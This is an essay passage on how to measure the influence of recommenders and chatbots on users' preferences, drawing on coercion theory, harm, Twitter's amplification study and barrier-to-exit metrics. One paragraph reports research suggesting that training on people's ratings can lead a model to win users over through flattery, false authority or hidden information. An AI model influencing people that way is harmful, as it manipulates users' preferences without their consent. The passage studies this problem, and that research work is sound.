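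More recent work on recommenders still relies on modelled users. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed mathematically what happens when an algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed while its recommendations change them. They found that an algorithm that mostly repeats what has worked can polarise users' preferences and leave them liking a narrower set of items. They did not test a penalty, but their result suggests a simpler measure, making the system try unfamiliar items more often. This requires no estimate of how Maya's tastes would have developed without the app, but it does not ensure that they stay close to that path.

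Chatbots would need a different version of the rule. Developers commonly train them on people's judgments of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a final-reward objective, which judges everything that happened by the preferences the person has at the end. That objective does badly in Bob's case even over a single step, because showing him the material converts him and the converted Bob rates it at +100, while leaving him alone earns only +10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on people's judgments can lead a model to win people over with flattery, an air of authority or hidden information.

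Asking users to rate an answer by the preferences they had before the conversation would remove the reward for informing them as well as the reward for winning them over. Maya liked the delivered meals before the chatbot told her how much salt was in them, and by that earlier preference she might have rated the correction as a nuisance. A rule that rewarded informing her but not winning her over would have to separate what she learned from what she came to want, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully do this.

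A trial with a recommender looks easier, because engagement is simple to record and companies already test new algorithms on randomly chosen users. To copy the 2022 method, a company would train the penalised recommender on records of its own users, then randomly assign people to that recommender, the ordinary one or a random feed for several months. It would also need to ask them about their tastes outside the app, since their choices in the app reflect what it offers. The random-feed group would be the hardest to run, because many people would leave and those who stayed would probably be unusual.

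## Measuring influence from a baseline without endorsing it

A company that ran such a trial could use the random-feed group only as a comparison, to measure how far the ordinary recommender had moved people. Nobody would have to claim that a random feed is good for users or train a system to imitate one. Whether the influence was acceptable would then depend on something other than the baseline, such as a law, a right or the users' own opinion. Philosophers and economists have tried to separate measurement from judgment in older debates about coercion, harm and the design of choices, and researchers have more recently tried it with social media feeds.

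### Threats and offers

Most philosophers who write about coercion think it works through threats, but a threat and an offer can have the same form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life". They differ in what happens to someone who refuses. The robber would leave her worse off than if they had never met, while the company would leave her as ill as she already was. Telling a threat from an offer therefore requires a baseline for comparison.

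Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article "Coercion" shaped the modern debate, described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and one of his examples shows how the two can conflict. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines.

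Papers on AI that call unassisted drift "natural" have this same ambiguity, since the word can mean either what would probably happen or what ought to happen. Ruth, the eighteen-year-old who wants to be a nurse, would probably give up the idea, but she ought to get a fair chance to study.

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers a life without beatings. This works badly for preference change, because the preference that would choose the baseline is the one in dispute. Ruth at eighteen would want to be compared with a future nurse, but the resigned Ruth she might become would not. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preference settle every case. The encyclopedia objects that workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who threatened to sack idlers would be coercing them.

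Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) instead builds a moral judgement into the baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions. Refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The slave's case meets both. A threat to trample a man's flowers unless he kills a stranger is wrong, but it does not coerce him in this sense because he could reasonably refuse.

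Wertheimer's baseline gives the right answer about the slave, but it is no longer independent of our moral judgement. Kiener reports the objection that such accounts are circular. If we have to know that a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive, we can't explain what is wrong with it by calling it coercive. The account also has trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", since most people would call that coercion and also think it justified.

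David Zimmerman's baseline takes account of the proposer's past conduct without using moral terms. He imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job at a wage that barely keeps him alive. The job improves his situation. But if the employer has stopped him from leaving, for example by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with the life he could have had without that interference, and the offer then looks coercive. The same comparison would apply to a company that first changed what Maya wants and then offered to satisfy the new want.

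The statistical baseline is still useful in the slave's case because it correctly shows that accepting the deal would spare him one beating, but it doesn't show that the deal is acceptable. According to Kiener, philosophers who keep morality out of the definition of coercion often admit that they need a separate value judgement to say when coercion invalidates consent. Measuring AI influence against the preference change that would happen without AI would likewise need a separate judgement about which influence is acceptable.

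### Harm

Judgements about harm rely on a similar comparison. On one standard account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose a quack persuades a patient to replace an effective medicine with sugar pills. The patient stays as ill as before, but he would have recovered on the medicine, so the quack has harmed him. In the same way, a system can influence Maya by preventing her preferences from changing.

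The size of a loss does not determine whether anyone did wrong. A surgeon who removes a kidney from a willing donor and a thief who takes one from an unwilling victim may leave the donor and the victim equally worse off than they would have been. Consent makes the difference, and we can't detect it by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. That comparison measures only the loss, which we then judge on other grounds.

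The account has a well-known fault, though. If two arsonists set fire to the same house, it implies that neither harmed the owner, because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway, and almost nobody accepts that conclusion.

### No neutral cafeteria

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein discuss a cafeteria director who has to put the food in some order and knows that the order affects what people take. In a longer article that year, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, they argue that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence choices because people's preferences are often ill-formed. They conclude that planners cannot avoid a form of paternalism and should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

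Two of the director's options closely resemble definitions of unassisted change. She could try to give customers what they would choose on their own, but that is hard to determine if they have no settled preferences before they see the food. She could also arrange the food at random. According to socialscience.international's *Libertarian Paternalism*, Sunstein and Thaler expect most observers to object to that too, and they consider it least objectionable to put the healthiest food first.

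The law professor Gregory Mitchell replied in *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron*. Critics like him can accept that every arrangement influences people and still deny that paternalism is unavoidable, because paternalism means choosing the arrangement for people's own good. A director who puts the heaviest dishes nearest the kitchen influences her customers without being paternalistic. This reply is fair, and it shows that influencing people is separate from having a justification for doing so.

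The lack of a neutral order doesn't prevent measurement either. Suppose that 60 of 100 customers take fruit when it comes first and 35 do when cake comes first. The choice between these two orders makes a difference of 25 customers, whichever order anyone considers normal. But nobody can say how many of the 60 would have taken fruit with no order at all. Likewise, a researcher can say how far an app moved Maya compared with a random or chronological feed, but not how far it moved her without naming a comparison.

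Showing people whatever is most relevant to them doesn't avoid this problem. Phillips-Brown (2024) argues in *Algorithmic neutrality* that even a search engine can't be neutral in this way. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure one, while another explains less but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people discuss far more. Relevance has several dimensions, including informativeness and popularity, and the concept of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count. Other values therefore have to decide the ranking. Knowing the searcher's purpose helps, but Phillips-Brown argues that it does not always determine which page should come first. A feed that shows Maya "relevant" articles is thus one more arrangement to compare with others.

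### Twitter's one per cent

In 2016 Twitter began to rank its users' home feeds by predicted relevance instead of showing them posts in reverse chronological order. It kept a randomly chosen 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of the users who had the ranked feed. They defined the amplification of a set of posts as:

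amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw them ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

If 30% of people with the ranked feed saw a party's posts on a given day and 20% of people with the chronological feed did, the amplification is 50%.

Huszár and colleagues applied the measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020. The ranked feed amplified all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing rival. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the gap was not statistically significant.

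One can accept these figures without approving of chronological feeds. The figures also don't show whether the gap was unfair, which may depend on its cause. The researchers could not identify the cause, though they mention that parties may use Twitter differently.

Choosing a baseline also did not settle how to measure amplification. When Huszár and colleagues calculated it for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. This is compatible with a difference in amplification between whole parties, because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, each of whom reaches ten people on the chronological feed and twenty on the ranked one, with no overlap between audiences on the chronological feed. Every politician's amplification is then 100%. If the ranked feed shows both left-wing politicians to the same twenty people and the right-wing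 ones to forty different people, amplification is 0% for the left-wing party and 100% for the right-wing one.

Researchers can also compare the same feeds by subtraction or division. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023) subtracts the number of an account's posts in people's chronological feeds from the number in their engagement-based feeds. By this measure, an account that goes from 50 posts to 70 gains more than one that goes from 1 to 3, though the smaller account gains far more if researchers divide instead.

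A measurement can also go out of date when the system changes. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares algorithmic and chronological feeds from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. Right-leaning accounts again gained more visibility than others, and Musk's own account gained disproportionately, which the 2021 figures could not have shown.

### Why the word may not suit a court

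Several proposed laws in the United States and Europe have used the word "amplification" without defining it precisely. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) find three common meanings. The word can mean that content reached more people than it would have under a different design, that a platform simply showed it, or that users saw it without asking for it or without knowing why. They conclude that the word is too ambiguous for laws that may affect free speech.

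A judge who chose the comparative meaning would still have to choose a baseline. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new item would be useless. The judge would also have to decide whether seeing a headline counts as exposure and how large a difference matters.

This argument is a convincing case against using the word, but not against making the comparison. One replacement that Stray and colleagues suggest is to say that some content had a certain percentage more reach in one named system than it would have had in another. That sentence is harder to misread because it includes the baseline.

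In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) say a usable measure should define the content and the baseline, count how often people saw the content, separate the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour, and state the period it covers. They call the result "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in what reaches people under one algorithm compared with another while users' behaviour stays the same.

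Holding behaviour constant makes sense for finding out what a ranking algorithm promotes, but it removes the effect that a study of preference change needs to measure. If Maya clicks on more angry columns in June because her feed has made her fonder of them, this definition tries to exclude the extra clicks. A high amplification figure for angry columns shows what the app offers her, but researchers need separate evidence of how her preferences change.

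### When every feed scores zero

Even a precisely stated comparison can mislead when several systems have the same effect, as with the two arsonists. Suppose Maya uses three news feeds, and any one of them would have raised her interest in sensational news from 0.50 to 0.70 over five years. Using all three also takes her to 0.70, and without any of them she would have stayed at 0.50. If we remove any one feed, she still reaches 0.70, so each feed's measured influence is zero. All three companies can accurately report that they had no influence, although together their feeds raised her interest by 0.20.

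A bigger experiment would not help, because removing one feed would in fact change nothing. The same method can also overcount. If two feeds raised Maya's interest only in combination, removing either would undo the whole change, so each would score 0.20, and the total of 0.40 would be twice the actual change.

Spillovers between users add another error. Experiments usually assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's result. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that theirs violates this assumption, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts that people with the ranked feed had shared. The researchers expect this to shrink the difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the ranking's effect.

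The same thing would happen to Maya. Suppose her interest would be 0.44 if nobody had the three feeds, because her friends would pass on fewer sensational stories. If she alone gives up the feeds, she ends at 0.50, so the comparison misses 0.06 of the feeds' influence. A small control group makes this worse, since nearly all of its members' friends still use the product.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives some evidence that studying individuals can miss effects on a whole platform. It finds that a chronological feed consistently reduces the segregation of online debate, meaning how far users divide into separate camps. Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant effect on individuals' polarisation when they switched people to X's chronological feed. The studies measure different things, so they don't contradict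 each other. The 2026 paper also finds that the chronological feed increased engagement in only about a third of the months, so a one-month trial could have got the direction of the effect over the year wrong.

A measurement can also miss past influence. Suppose each company starts a new baseline every January, and Maya's interest rises by 0.04 a year. Each annual report covers at most that year's 0.04, even if it treats the three feeds together. A regulator that investigates only changes above 0.05 would never look into the total rise of 0.20 over five years. If the feeds keep her at 0.70 in the sixth year, and she would now stay there without them, that year's figure is zero.

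In *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich show how a system can build its past influence into its own baseline. People usually use "the algorithm" to mean the ranking of a platform's main feed. But the platform also suggests accounts to follow, ranks search results, moderates posts and applies hand-written rules. All of these affect whom people follow, so they also affect a chronological feed, which consists of posts from those accounts. Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system.

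Researchers simulated a platform with 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. At every step, the ranking showed users the posts closest to their interests, but gave some favoured accounts an undeserved boost. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 steps, the researchers divided how often the favoured accounts appeared in the ranked feed by how often they appeared in a chronological one.

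When the boost stayed the same throughout, they measured no amplification, however large the boost was, because it had already won the favoured accounts enough extra followers to make them just as prominent in the chronological feed. If the earlier ranking had been fair, the same calculation would have shown that a large boost gave them about four times as many appearances as the chronological feed. When a strong past boost gave way to a small one, the favoured accounts even seemed to be at a disadvantage. For example, suppose past favouritism has tripled an account's appearances in the chronological feed, and the current ranking gives it only twice its original number. The measured ratio is then two thirds.

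Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real users do not follow accounts at random, so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it is on any platform. They also call the Twitter study the best example to date of measuring amplification on a real platform. Its control group had never had the ranked feed, so the ranking could not directly affect whom they followed, but biased search results or account suggestions still could.

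### Reporting several comparisons

Stray and colleagues recommend comparing more than two algorithms, since no baseline is correct for every purpose. The same approach would work for Maya's three feeds:

| What the researcher removes | Maya's interest after five years | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| One feed | 0.70 | 0 |
| All three feeds, for Maya | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All three feeds, for everyone | 0.44 | 0.26 |
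| All three feeds, for Maya, in the fifth year only | 0.66 | 0.04 |

These invented figures describe the same person, and none of them is wrong. A company deciding whether to change its own product needs the comparison that removes one feed, while a regulator concerned about sensational news feeds in general needs the one that removes all three for everyone. Choosing a comparison because it fits a decision doesn't require thinking that Maya ought to be at 0.44.

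With this approach, a company can publish whichever figure suits it. A regulator could prevent that by fixing the list of comparisons before anyone collects data. The comparisons also require different experiments. Researchers can pay people to give up all three feeds, but to learn what happens when everyone gives them up, they would have to run the experiment on whole towns or countries. Stray and colleagues suggest trying an algorithm in one country at a time and keeping a permanent control group, as Twitter did, though they don't consider either a perfect solution. Nobody can create a permanent control group after a product has reached everyone.

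Removing similar systems together also requires deciding which systems belong in the group. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that when a group harms or benefits people together, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the outcome by all acting differently. In Maya's case, this rule includes the three feeds and leaves out her weather app. If television alone would also have raised her interest to 0.70, the group has to include the broadcasters too. That is reasonable, but the figure then describes the joint influence of much of the news industry and shows little about any one company.

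A regulator who needs to divide the 0.20 among the feeds could average what each feed adds over every order in which Maya might have started using them. The first feed adds 0.20 and the later ones add nothing. Each feed comes first in a third of the possible orders, so its share is about 0.067. Economists call this share the Shapley value. Under this method the companies can't all report zero, but it is a convention for dividing responsibility, and no experiment could show that one feed moved Maya by 0.067.

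### Measuring from what ought to have happened

A moralised baseline like Wertheimer's would compare Maya's wants with those she would have had if everyone who influenced her had respected her rights. It is attractive as a standard because it would exclude deceptive adverts and include a fair chance for Ruth to study.

A world with only fair influences is a poor baseline for measuring a system's influence, because the comparison mixes that influence with everyone else's. Suppose misleading adverts have given Maya a taste for delivered meals, and her chatbot has never mentioned food. Her preferences differ a good deal from what they would be in a world of honest adverts, but the chatbot did not cause the difference. Researchers also cannot observe that world, so they would have to guess both what fairness requires and how people would have responded to it.

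Wertheimer's concern with rights works better as a test of conduct. A regulator can ask whether the chatbot deceived Maya, exploited a weakness or left her no reasonable way to refuse, and then use a factual baseline to measure how much difference that conduct made. If the regulator finds a wrong, the size of the effect helps it decide how much compensation to award and whether to address a deception that moved a million people slightly before one that moved a few people a lot.

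People's own views could also determine which influences are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that methods based on random feeds or causal paths ignore whether a user welcomes a change. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender's recipes gave him the taste, distance from a baseline would count this the same as an unwanted craving. They propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their wishes about their own tastes, and ask for consent before changing what people want. This is a good objection to penalising every departure from unassisted drift, but it does not remove the need to measure influence, since a person can only welcome or reject an influence that somebody has identified. Ashton and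 Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change the meta-preferences and then satisfy them. A baseline could help detect this by showing whether the meta-preferences had changed too.

### How hard it is to change

Another approach measures how much effort it takes a person to change, rather than where she would have ended up. Rakova and Chowdhury proposed such a measure, barrier-to-exit, in 2019, and *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings. For each period and type of book, the method adds up a reader's ratings, weighted by how well each book fits the type, to get a score. Her usual range is the average of her recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. The barrier is the sum of her scores in the periods between a score above that range and a later one below it.

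Suppose Maya's usual range for thrillers is 5 to 18 and, for simplicity, stays fixed. If her scores are 20, 14, 12, 10 and 4, her barrier is 14 + 12 + 10 = 36. If she loses interest faster and scores 20, 12 and 4, it is only 12. The idea is that a system that is slow to update its picture of her makes her send more signals before it registers that she has changed.

Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. After allowing for how many books people rated, the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the twenty years. This is consistent with recommenders making tastes harder to change, but Rystrøm says the study offers no "smoking gun". The barrier could be measured only for people who rated many books and whose scores fell from above their range to below it, which left about 50,000 users, well under 1%. Ratings are also a small part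 of what Amazon's recommender learns from, since it can use purchases and browsing too.

The measure doesn't assume that anyone's unassisted tastes were good, but it still relies on a baseline. The 43% figure comes from comparing later readers with earlier ones, and much besides the recommender changed in those twenty years. Someone who slowly tires of thrillers with no software involved will also have a high barrier, while someone who drops them overnight will have none, because she has no scores in between. To attribute the growth to Amazon, a researcher would need similar readers who had not used its recommendations, which brings back the problem of finding an untouched control group.

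Rystrøm suggests that researchers could also create fake profiles and observe how a recommender treats them. They could set up a profile that rates only thrillers for a few months, switch it to gardening books and measure how long the recommender keeps suggesting thrillers. This would test whether the recommender adjusts when a reader's interests change, and researchers would not have to guess how those interests would have changed without it. The test could not show how recommendations change people's tastes, because a fake profile does not have real tastes.
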